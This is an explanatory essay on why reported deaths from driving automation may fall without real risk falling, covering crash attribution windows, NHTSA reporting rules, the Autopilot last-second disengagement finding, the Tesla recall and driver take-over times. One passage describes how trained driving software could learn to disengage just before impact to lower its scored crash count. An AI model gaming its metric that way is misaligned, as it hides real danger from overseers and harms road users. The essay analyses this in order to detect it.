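# How counted deaths from automated driving can fall while the real risk does not: crash attribution, handover timing and reporting rules

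## How a road death comes to be counted against a driving system

Driving automation uses a vehicle's own sensors, software and actuators to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating that a human driver would otherwise do. Private cars with partial automation are common on American roads, and a much smaller number of driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. People have died in crashes involving both, but it is hard to find out how many. A death is counted against a driving system only if somebody connects it to the system and the connection counts under the rules being used. A fall in the count alone therefore doesn't show whether driving has become safer or a smaller share of the deaths is being connected to the system.

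Most of the evidence comes from the United States. The main reporting rule there is *Standing General Order 2021-01* (SGO), issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The SGO requires named companies to report certain crashes that happen while a driving system is on or shortly after it turns off.

### Who has to watch the road

The standard scale, set by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, adopts the SAE definitions. A Level 1 system can help with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system handles both at once in some circumstances, but the driver must supervise it throughout, watching the road and being ready to steer or brake without any prompt.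 Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Level 2 systems are already on millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page.

Systems at Levels 3, 4 and 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS) because they perform the whole driving task while in use. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat does not have to drive but must take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, needs no one to take over within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, hours and other conditions it was designed for), so anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 5 system would work the same way without those limits.

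The difference between Level 2 and an ADS is who has to watch the road, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car can drive for an hour without the driver's help and still be Level 2, and the driver should have been watching for the whole hour. Having a person behind the wheel does not make an ADS a Level 2 system. NHTSA's order treats a prototype robotaxi with a safety operator on board as an ADS because its developers intend it to become one.

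A system is engaged when it is on and controlling the vehicle, though the order uses the word more broadly and includes even a failed attempt to switch the system on shortly before the crash. Disengagement is the end of that control. The driver can disengage the system by braking, turning the wheel or pressing a button; the system can disengage itself when it reaches its limits; or another safety function, such as automatic emergency braking, can override it. A handover is a disengagement that leaves a human driving. In a Level 2 car, that human is supposed to be supervising already, so a handover may take only an instant. A Level 4 taxi with an empty front seat has no driver to hand over to, so handovers just before a crash are mainly a problem with Level 2 cars, Level 3 cars and test vehicles.

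### One crash, from impact to statistic

In an invented case, a man is going home along a county highway on an October evening in his own car, with its Level 2 system on. A motorcyclist ahead of him slows to turn left, but the car does not slow down. Two seconds before impact, the driver looks up and stamps on the brake, which switches the system off. An ambulance takes the motorcyclist to hospital, where she dies eleven days later.

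The system was engaged during the approach that produced the crash, but not at the moment of impact. A statistic limited to systems that were on at impact would leave this death out. Most counting rules therefore have an attribution window, a period before impact during which any engagement makes the crash count as the system's. The window in the current SGO is 30 seconds, so this crash falls well inside it.

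The maker then has to learn of the crash, because the order requires companies, not drivers, to report, and only once they have notice, meaning information about the crash from any source. If the car sends data to its maker over a mobile network (telematics), the company may know within minutes. Otherwise, it has to hear from the customer, a lawyer, a journalist or someone else with a reason to contact it. NHTSA acknowledges that the makers of privately owned Level 2 cars may never learn of a crash. Even a driver who does call may not mention that the system was on.

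A crash the maker learns of must also meet the reporting threshold, the minimum harm or damage that makes a crash reportable. Any death meets it, and so would the ambulance ride alone. A death can still go unreported if the crash did not happen on a publicly accessible road, or if the company is not one of those to which NHTSA has addressed the order.

The report is due five days after the maker receives notice of the crash. If the maker learned of the crash on the night it happened, the motorcyclist is still alive when the report is due, and the company correctly records an injury. If it later hears that she died, it must file an update, but it has no duty to find out. If nobody tells the company, the data will continue to show an injury instead of a death. The report can also misclassify the driving system. NHTSA notes that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified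 Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2.

The last step is to divide the number of deaths by exposure, the miles or hours over which crashes could have occurred, because a count means little without it. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so anyone who wants a rate must find the mileage elsewhere. They must also choose which miles to use, such as those driven with the system on or all the miles driven by cars that have it, and the same death can yield quite different rates depending on that choice.

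### The chain as a formula

Leaving the denominator aside, the steps multiply:

counted deaths = real deaths × share attributed × share noticed × share reportable × share correctly reported

"Real deaths" here means all the deaths that the system's use causes or fails to prevent. No record contains that number. It would include, for example, the death of a driver who has lost the habit of watching the road, takes over at an exit and crashes a minute later. Each share is a fraction of the deaths left after the previous step, so the share noticed is the share of *attributed* deaths that the maker learns about. The shares can therefore be multiplied even if they influence one another.

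The figures below are made up, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Case | Real deaths | Attributed | Noticed | Reportable | Correctly reported | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 67 |
| Narrower attribution rule | 100 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 52 |
| Poorer telematics | 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 42 |
| Narrower rule and poorer telematics | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 33 |
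| Half as many real deaths | 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 34 |
| Perfect telematics | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 84 |

In the fourth case, a narrower rule and worse data links bring the count down to 33 without saving anyone, while in the fifth, saving fifty people brings it down to 34. Someone who sees only the last column can't work out the five unknowns behind each count.

In the last case, by contrast, a maker's count rises by a quarter when it fits better data links and changes nothing else. NHTSA warns of much the same effect in its own data. A manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without it, simply because it learns of more.

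The formula describes losses, but a count can also be too high. The SGO covers crashes by involvement rather than fault, so the data include a fatal crash in which a speeding driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light. Several companies may report the same crash, and it can appear twice if the reports contain too little detail for NHTSA to match them. In that case the last "share" in the formula rises above one. These errors don't reliably cancel the losses, which is another reason to know each share and not just their product.

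### Who counts in the United States

Most American road statistics start with a police officer's crash report. Police report more than six million crashes a year, and NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026) describes the national sample the agency draws from them. The 2024 sample began with 51,807 reports. Working only from the police report, coders record about 120 items, including the highest level of automation in the vehicle and the highest level engaged at the time of the crash. Officers can see damage to a vehicle, but they usually have to learn from the driver whether software was steering seconds before the crash, and the driver may be unable or unwilling to tell them. The sample also includes less than one report in a hundred, so it is poorly suited to counting deaths under one particular system.

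The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which dates from 1975, is a full census of road deaths. Under the Alaska Department of Transportation's *FARS Criteria*, the crash must involve a motor vehicle in transport on a public road, and the death must result directly from the crash, must not result from deliberate intent, and must follow within 30 days (720 hours). The motorcyclist in the invented crash, who died on the eleventh day, would be counted, but would not have been if she had died on the thirty-fifth. Streetsblog USA's *When Victims Die More Than 30 Days After a Crash* (2024) reports that the limit excludes nearly a thousand people a year, a small number against an annual toll in the tens of thousands. One of them was Ben Sears, a nine-year-old hit by a pick-up driver while crossing a street in 2016. The SGO's definitions include no such limit, so a death can appear in NHTSA's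 automation data but not in its census.

Before 2021 the agency had little information linking deaths to driving systems. Manufacturers sent it quarterly "early warning" reports, but, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain, these had to include a death only if a third party was already claiming a defect, and they did not identify which vehicles had an ADS or a Level 2 system. The SGO of June 2021 was meant to provide that information. NHTSA amended it in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The latest version took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs for three years from its date of issue. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. It had received fourteen public comments, many proposing changes, but left the order unchanged.

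The order now names 106 companies, from which NHTSA expects about 3,700 first reports a year on Level 2 crashes and about 5,400 on ADS crashes. It expects more ADS reports even though Level 2 systems are on millions of cars and ADS vehicles still run mostly in limited fleets. An ADS crash is reportable at a much lower level of damage, and NHTSA assumes that ADS companies normally monitor all their crashes, while a Level 2 maker may learn of a crash only when someone calls to report it. The totals therefore cannot establish that an ADS is more dangerous, or how much of the gap reflects a real difference in risk.

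Companies also publish their own safety figures. Each company chooses the attribution window, which kinds of crash count and which miles to divide by, so its figures may not match the federal data even when both are accurate.

### Gaming and counting artefacts

The 30-day limit can produce a counting artefact, a rise or fall in the count that the counting rule causes without anyone intending it. If better intensive care keeps a patient alive for five weeks instead of three before she dies, the census total is one lower, even though the same number of people have died.

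Gaming the count means making a change because it lowers the count, even though it does not lower the risk. A company that improves its brakes purely to get better numbers is not gaming the count, because the better brakes make the road safer. Nor is a company that hears of fewer crashes because it fitted a cheaper modem to save a few dollars per car, since its motive was to save money. Its count still falls without any fall in risk, just as it would if the company had removed the modem to avoid learning of crashes.

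The count alone therefore can't show why a system was changed. A software update might make a Level 2 system stop steering one second earlier when it predicts a collision. The engineers may have thought that an alarm and a free steering wheel would give the driver a last chance to avoid the crash, or someone may have noticed that crashes are left out of a statistic if the system is off at impact. Either way, the car behaves identically and the count falls by the same amount. Telling the two motives apart requires evidence such as design documents, internal messages, whether the update came soon after a change in the reporting rules, and whether anyone tested if the extra second helped drivers.

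A driving system could learn to switch off just before a crash without anyone intending it. Developers train some driving software by scoring its behaviour and keeping what scores well. If the score counts only crashes in which the system was still on at impact, a version that switches off just before impact scores better than one that stays on and brakes, so training will tend to keep it. It makes sense to call this gaming too, because the lower count is the reason the behaviour exists. But there may be no incriminating message to find. The evidence would have to come from the scoring rule and the training records, and best of all from retraining the software with every crash in the score to see whether the behaviour disappears.

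The correction to the death count is the same whether an undercount is an artefact of the reporting rule or the result of a company or training process optimising for a low count, but the remedy differs. A better rule will fix an artefact, whereas a company or training process that optimises for the count will optimise for the new count too. The cause also affects what the law can penalise. The NHTSA order sets civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond on time, fully or truthfully. If a design keeps a crash outside the attribution window, the company has no report to file and so, on a plain reading, cannot be penalised for a late, incomplete or untruthful one.

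## What NHTSA found about Autopilot switching off just before impact

In June 2022 NHTSA reported that in a group of sixteen crashes, Tesla's Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, on average. The timing is much like that of the invented software update described above, which stops steering a second before a collision. NHTSA's finding was narrower than some press accounts suggested when they treated the two as alike, and most of what the agency later published concerned the drivers.

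The finding came from a defect investigation, PE21-020, which NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened in August 2021 because Teslas with Autopilot engaged had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped to deal with earlier crashes. NHTSA's opening notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), covered eleven crashes, which had injured 17 people and killed one. The office opens a case as a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may end in a recall.

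NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the notice that upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA22-002, covered sixteen crashes. The agency had dropped one of the original eleven because the vehicle the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with no lights on. It had added six others, including some crashes into the cushioned trucks that protect road maintenance crews. Three of the six happened after the investigation opened, and Tesla had identified two more in answer to the agency's questions. The agency learned of the last, a 2020 crash into a police vehicle in Texas, only in March 2022, through the SGO.

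All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the type of road Tesla designed Autopilot for. The forward collision warning went off immediately before impact in most of them, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact", and a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 100 feet in one second.

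### What the average leaves open

Fortune (2022) reported the sub-second figure as an average, but Futurism left out "on average" and reported it as though it applied to the sixteen crashes generally. TweakTown's headline, *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash*, made the shutoff sound routine, although the article quoted NHTSA's sentence in full.

The missing words matter because very different sets of crashes can have an average below one second. Autopilot might have switched off 0.9 seconds before impact in all sixteen. It might have switched off 0.2 seconds before impact in fifteen and ten seconds before in the other, for an average of about 0.8. Or it might have stayed on until impact in twelve (counted as zero) and switched off three seconds before in the other four, for an average of 0.75. NHTSA didn't publish the individual times or their range, or explain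 how it treated any crash in which Autopilot was still on at impact.

A count limited to crashes where the system was on at impact would leave out all sixteen crashes in the first two cases but only four in the third. We can't tell from the published average which case is closest to the truth.

The times between Autopilot switching off and impact averaged less than one second across the 16 crashes, so they total less than 16 seconds. No single time can exceed that total, so all 16 crashes would fall within a 30-second attribution window. NHTSA (2022) used a window of that length when it asked Tesla for more crash data in August, so whatever caused the late disengagements, they did not remove these crashes from the investigation.

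The sixteen crashes are also a selected group. NHTSA picked them because a Tesla using Autopilot had hit a vehicle at an emergency scene or a road maintenance truck. The timing may be quite different in other crashes, such as when a car slides off a wet bend, so the average shouldn't be applied to Autopilot crashes in general.

NHTSA said it upgraded the case to explore whether Autopilot made crashes more likely by undermining the driver's supervision. It did not say that Tesla had built Autopilot to switch off to escape blame. Futurism also drew a more modest conclusion, that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that seemed to exonerate Autopilot. That conclusion holds even when the figure is read as an average. If Autopilot can switch off half a second before a collision, showing that it was off at impact does very little to clear it, whatever made it switch off.

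### What the drivers were doing

In the crashes with video, a driver looking ahead could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, or more than 800 feet at 70 miles an hour. NHTSA had further data for eleven of the sixteen crashes, and none of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

Yet these drivers seem to have been doing what the car asked of them. All eleven cars detected hands on the wheel leading up to the crash. Only two of the drivers had received an attention alert in the last five minutes, and four of the cars had given no alert at all during the final stretch of Autopilot use. NHTSA also reviewed a broader set of crashes at the same stage. Of the 43 with detailed logs, 37 showed the driver's hands on the wheel in the last second before the crash. A driver could evidently satisfy the hands-on-wheel check without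 watching the road.

The agency closed the engineering analysis in April 2024 with much more evidence. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's closing summary, reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It kept 467 after excluding those with too little data, another driver at fault or no relevant link to the case. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. Driver misuse that NHTSA considered foreseeable appeared to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

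A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), contains the timing data. The agency examined 143 of the frontal crashes in detail, and for 109 of them it could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
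| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |
| Total | 109 | 100% |

An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react in more than half of the crashes, and less than two seconds in only eight. NHTSA believed that prompt action could have reduced the severity of even the crashes with the least warning.

For 135 incidents, the agency could also see from the vehicle's data what the driver did. The driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82 percent of these incidents, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent. Together, these figures imply that in at least 60 percent of the incidents, the driver had neither braked nor steered by one second before the crash.

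One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic when it hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

These figures are strong evidence that most of the drivers in the crashes were not supervising properly, but weaker evidence of how much Autopilot contributed to that. The data cover only crashes, so they leave out any driver who looked up with four seconds to go and braked in time. NHTSA also did not compare the figures with a matched group of people who crashed while driving manually, some of whom will also have braked late or not at all. The time for which a hazard was visible probably also overstates the time drivers had to react. Someone supervising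 Autopilot may see a stopped fire engine six seconds ahead, reasonably expect the car to slow down, and use up part of the six seconds before noticing that it isn't slowing.

### What can end Autopilot in the last second

None of this explains why Autopilot switched off when it did. At least four technical mechanisms can make it disengage just before impact, and more than one may operate in the same crash.

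The simplest explanation for Autopilot switching off just before impact is that the driver ends it, for example by braking. Autopilot combines two Tesla features, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and distance, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Turning the wheel hard enough cancels Autosteer but can leave the cruise control running. This also led to crashes when drivers cancelled Autosteer by accident. In the eleven crashes with data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, so a driver who ended Autopilot to avoid the collision most likely did so in the last two seconds. An alarm sounding and a driver braking hard at the last moment would fit very well with the finding that Autopilot switched off, on average, less than a second before impact.

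The figures in NHTSA's closing report can't confirm this because they group drivers who never braked with drivers who braked in the final second. That grouping makes sense for judging attention, since neither group braked in time, but it obscures what switched Autopilot off. A driver who braked half a second before impact probably switched it off by braking, while a driver who never touched the brake or the wheel did not switch it off.

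Emergency braking may also switch Autopilot off. It intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes, so it could explain at most about half of the disengagements. But NHTSA's published findings don't establish that emergency braking ends Autopilot in a Tesla, or whether the braking or the disengagement came first in these crashes. The driver may have braked in response to the alarm and switched Autopilot off before the emergency braking began.

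A third possibility is that the software loses something it needs to continue, such as a usable camera image or a clear path ahead. A system that never recognises a stopped truck will not hand over because of it and may drive on. If it recognises the truck only when the truck fills the view, it may be left without a valid path a fraction of a second before impact. This could plausibly explain some of the sixteen crashes, but NHTSA has not published evidence that it happened in them.

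The closest evidence concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that the cameras' visibility was degraded, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. These crashes show that a Tesla system can fail to detect degraded visibility until it is too late for the driver to do much. However, a late alert does not show that the system disengaged late, and FSD is a different system from the Autopilot of 2018 to 2022.

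In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also asked Tesla which visibility conditions cause FSD to hand over control, how much time passes between the alert and the disengagement, and whether the car brakes or steers at or before the disengagement. Tesla's answers would describe the system's intended behavior. NHTSA requested crash logs and video too, which may show what the system did in the crashes.

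The last route to a shutdown is impact detection. When a car's crash sensors register a collision, they activate the restraint control module, the computer that fires the airbags, and the car may shut down driver assistance as part of the same response. This can't explain a shutdown that actually came before first contact, which is how NHTSA described the average, but it could still affect the average slightly. If Autopilot ran until the collision in some of the sixteen crashes, those crashes would count as zeros and lower the average. A small mismatch between the clocks of two onboard computers could also make a shutdown caused by the impact appear to come just before it.

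Vehicle data could resolve most of the uncertainty about why Autopilot switched off. In its August 2022 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to supply, for each listed crash, the timing of the collision warning, the timing of any emergency braking and how much it slowed the car, and the driver's steering, accelerator and brake inputs relative to impact. Comparing these with the time Autopilot switched off would show whether the driver or the emergency braking had acted first. If neither had, the most likely explanation would be that the software had switched Autopilot off itself, but the letter's list of crash data did not include the reason Autopilot ended.

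The 2024 closing documents don't break down disengagements by cause or revisit the sub-second average, so the public can work out only a limited amount about the sixteen crashes. Emergency braking was not involved in about half of them, and in the eleven with data, drivers were not trying to avoid the collision early. The published figures don't show whether Autopilot switched off because the driver braked at the last moment or because the software ended control itself, and they can't be used to test motive.

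Newer crashes raise the same difficulty. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver in a fatal crash in Harris County, Texas, told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving assistance system at the time. His statement is a reason to check the logs. Without them, outsiders cannot establish whether the system was on, when it switched off or what switched it off.

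### Recall 23V838 and the doubts about it

NHTSA could act without settling why Autopilot switched off, because its case rested on the drivers' inattention. Its 2022 upgrade notice said that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the way the system works. A design that lets supervision lapse can therefore be unsafe, even if the company blames the crash on a driver who ignored the road.

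NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot did much of the driving but did comparatively little to keep the driver involved. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought Tesla's approach could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

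After meetings with NHTSA that began in October 2023, Tesla filed a recall on December 12 covering 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) described the defect as the possibility that the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent driver misuse. Tesla also stated in the report that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion in the filing, which is true of the wording of the defect but leaves out Tesla's disagreement.

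The remedy was a free software update, sent to the cars over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides it into five parts:

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and with which an accidental steering override also cancels the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway
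- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings
- larger and higher alerts on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y

The first of the five alters what the car does after a driver overrides the steering. None of them is aimed at how early Autopilot gives up control when a collision is coming. If the recall works, it will be because more drivers are watching the road when Autopilot gives up control.

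On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis, NHTSA opened a new investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency had already identified 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of control on slippery roads and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three crash types from the original investigation were still occurring.

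The update might have prevented many other crashes, so twenty crashes in a little over four months don't show that it failed. To work out the crash rate, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update.

NHTSA's other objections were to the update's design. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road that received the update, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after Autopilot comes on, but when the agency's test centre covered the cabin camera and compared cars before and after the update, it found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had separately released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these had not been part of the recall. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie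 Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with".

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, had the update by the end of 2025. This figure measures installation, not whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome of its inquiry into the remedy.

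In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the Transportation Secretary about an NBC News report that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he asked, among other things, whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed. In a 2024 test, the agency had found that obstructing the camera did not change when the warnings began.

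## Whether a last-second handover is gaming or a legitimate fallback

When Autopilot switches off less than a second before impact, the driver is in sole charge of the car as it hits. An engineer may see this as the software correctly giving up control, while the driver's lawyer may see it as the company leaving its customer to take the blame. The average timing that NHTSA published for the sixteen crashes is consistent with either view.

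### Reasons to switch off

Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance, the driver is responsible for the whole trip. The system does not completely take over the driving task, "thus the responsibility remains with the driver". On this view, the system does not hand over the task when it switches off, because the driver already had it and only loses some help with it.

Continued automated steering sometimes does more harm than good. Suppose a fire engine fills the camera image and the software can no longer find a clear path. Disengaging the steering is at least predictable, whereas software that keeps steering has to guess and may take the car onto the shoulder where the firefighters are standing.

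Emergency braking is another reason for the system to switch off. If cruise control is set to hold 70 miles an hour when emergency braking activates, the two can send conflicting commands to the same brakes and motor. Giving emergency braking priority and shutting off cruise control is a simple way to prevent that. The driver's braking needs priority too, because a system that kept driving the car forward while the driver braked would be far more dangerous than one that switched off.

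### Reasons to object

A driver who is handed control one second before a crash takes on all of the responsibility but can hardly change what happens. Hard braking slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so a car doing 70 miles an hour that brakes hard for the full second hits at about 52. That removes some 45 percent of its kinetic energy and could well decide whether somebody lives. But the driver can brake for the full second only with a foot already on the brake. If it takes 0.7 seconds to press the pedal, the car loses about 5 miles an hour, and if it takes two seconds, the car hits at 70.

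A computer can brake almost instantly, so automated braking can use nearly all of the last second before a crash. None of the reasons for switching off automated driving requires the car to stop braking. Software that can no longer find a path can give up the steering and still slow the car, and the driver can add to that braking. A critic can therefore accept the engineering case for giving up the steering and still object if the car doesn't slow down.

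The objection doesn't depend on motive. The driver is just as stuck whether or not the timing counts as gaming.

### How long drivers take to regain control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which people took over from a system at Level 2 or above. The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition. Take-over time is the time from the alert, or from the event that called for action, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

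| Condition | Averages pooled | Mean take-over time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | 2.72 s | 1.45 s |
| Level 2 | 62 | 2.14 s | 1.17 s |
| Level 3 and above | 458 | 2.80 s | 1.47 s |
| High urgency | 295 | 2.25 s | 0.81 s |
| Low urgency | 83 | 3.95 s | 2.35 s |
| Holding a device | 108 | 3.61 s | 1.46 s |
| Not holding a device | 371 | 2.54 s | 1.42 s |

The standard deviations measure how much the averages varied, so we can't use them to estimate what share of individual drivers would respond within a second. High urgency mostly means that a collision was at most eight seconds away.

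The Level 2 mean is more than two seconds, but drivers take longer when they have more time, so these figures overstate how long people need under pressure. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers who had only three seconds took 1.14 seconds on average. The lowest of the 520 averages was 0.69 seconds. In one experiment people took 0.87 seconds on average, but their only task was to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared.

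A driver who expects a one-second handover and has nothing to decide might get a foot to the brake within that second, so it is too strong to say that no human could use one. Even then, take-over time ends when the driver first acts, and the car still needs time to slow down or swerve.

Real drivers may be slower than the studies suggest. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people were about a second faster at their second take-over than at their first. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. But real drivers may also be faster, because nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where nobody is in danger and people may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also excluded studies that made participants keep a hand on the wheel, as Autopilot does. Autopilot drivers whose hands are already in place may react sooner, at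 least if they respond by steering.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their average response times to set a safe handover time, because crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. They also found that conditions with longer averages tended to have more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), which suggests that the slowest drivers take longer in those conditions too.

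A fast response can also be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, links shorter take-over times to harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Emergencies probably explain part of this, since they produce both quick reactions and collisions. The review also links alerts to 64.7 percent shorter take-over times. It associates urgent requests with longer times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found shorter ones, but this may be because they rated the urgency of the situation rather than of the alert.

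Drivers take over better when they have more notice. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles (2018)* built statistical models from 753 take-overs in simulators and checked them against 729 others. The models predicted the probability of a crash well. The time available, traffic density and practice at taking over strongly affected performance, while the driver's age and activity before the take-over explained only a little of the variation.

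Much of the disagreement about Autopilot is over when to start measuring the driver's time to react. Defenders of the late switch-off can measure from when the hazard comes into view, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road. Measured that way, an attentive driver would have had at least two seconds in all but eight of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA could time. A typical driver needs about two seconds to start responding, so most of these drivers had time to do something useful.

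Critics measure the driver's time to respond from the moment the driver has some reason to think the car isn't handling the situation. If there is no alert, the driver has to notice that the car has not begun to slow. Researchers call this a silent failure, and *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, lists it among the factors that significantly change take-over time. Measuring from the hazard is right for judging whether the driver was paying attention, but judging whether the handover helped requires measuring from the alert or the switch-off, whichever came first. In most of the sixteen crashes, the collision warning came only immediately before impact.

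### What an orderly handover requires

At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road, so the time to take over can be counted only from the system's takeover request. UN Regulation No. 157 (UN, 2023) sets out what must happen after that request for Level 3 automated lane keeping on roads with a physical barrier between directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

The request is called a transition demand. It starts a fixed sequence:

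- At the start, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and the system keeps driving.
- By 4 seconds at the latest, the warning escalates and includes something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
- If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

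At the regulation's top speed of 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and about another 160 while stopping at that rate. If the driver never responds and the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre starts, it will stop about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the demand began. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

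The system also has to check that somebody is able to take over. It must demand a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs such as blinking or head movement, warn the driver if it detects too few, and demand a takeover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. During a demand, the driver can switch the system off only by overriding it while holding the wheel, or by taking hold of the wheel and being visibly attentive, for instance by looking at the road. These requirements are much stricter than Autopilot's hands-on-wheel check was.

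No system can give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle it detects three seconds away. In that case, the regulation requires the system to deal with the emergency itself, braking as hard as necessary. It must continue this manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off, and it may delay the driver's switch-off until the danger has passed. Where a collision may be unavoidable, "the system shall not deactivate or unreasonably switch the control strategy". If the driver switches it off, automatic emergency braking must stay available.

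These requirements don't apply to Autopilot, which is a Level 2 system. A Level 3 car needs sensors and backup functions that a Level 2 car may not have, so it would be unfair to treat every departure from the requirements as a fault. But the regulation requires a system that can no longer avoid a crash to keep trying to make it less severe, which undermines the idea that imminent danger is in itself a good reason to switch off.

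The timings come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. That series also raised the maximum speed and added provisions on the minimum risk manoeuvre, according to *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a fifth supplement to the series for a vote in June 2026, along with new amendments to the Level 2 rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the new UN regulation is number 185, and late edits changed its fallback requirements.

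### The moral crumple zone

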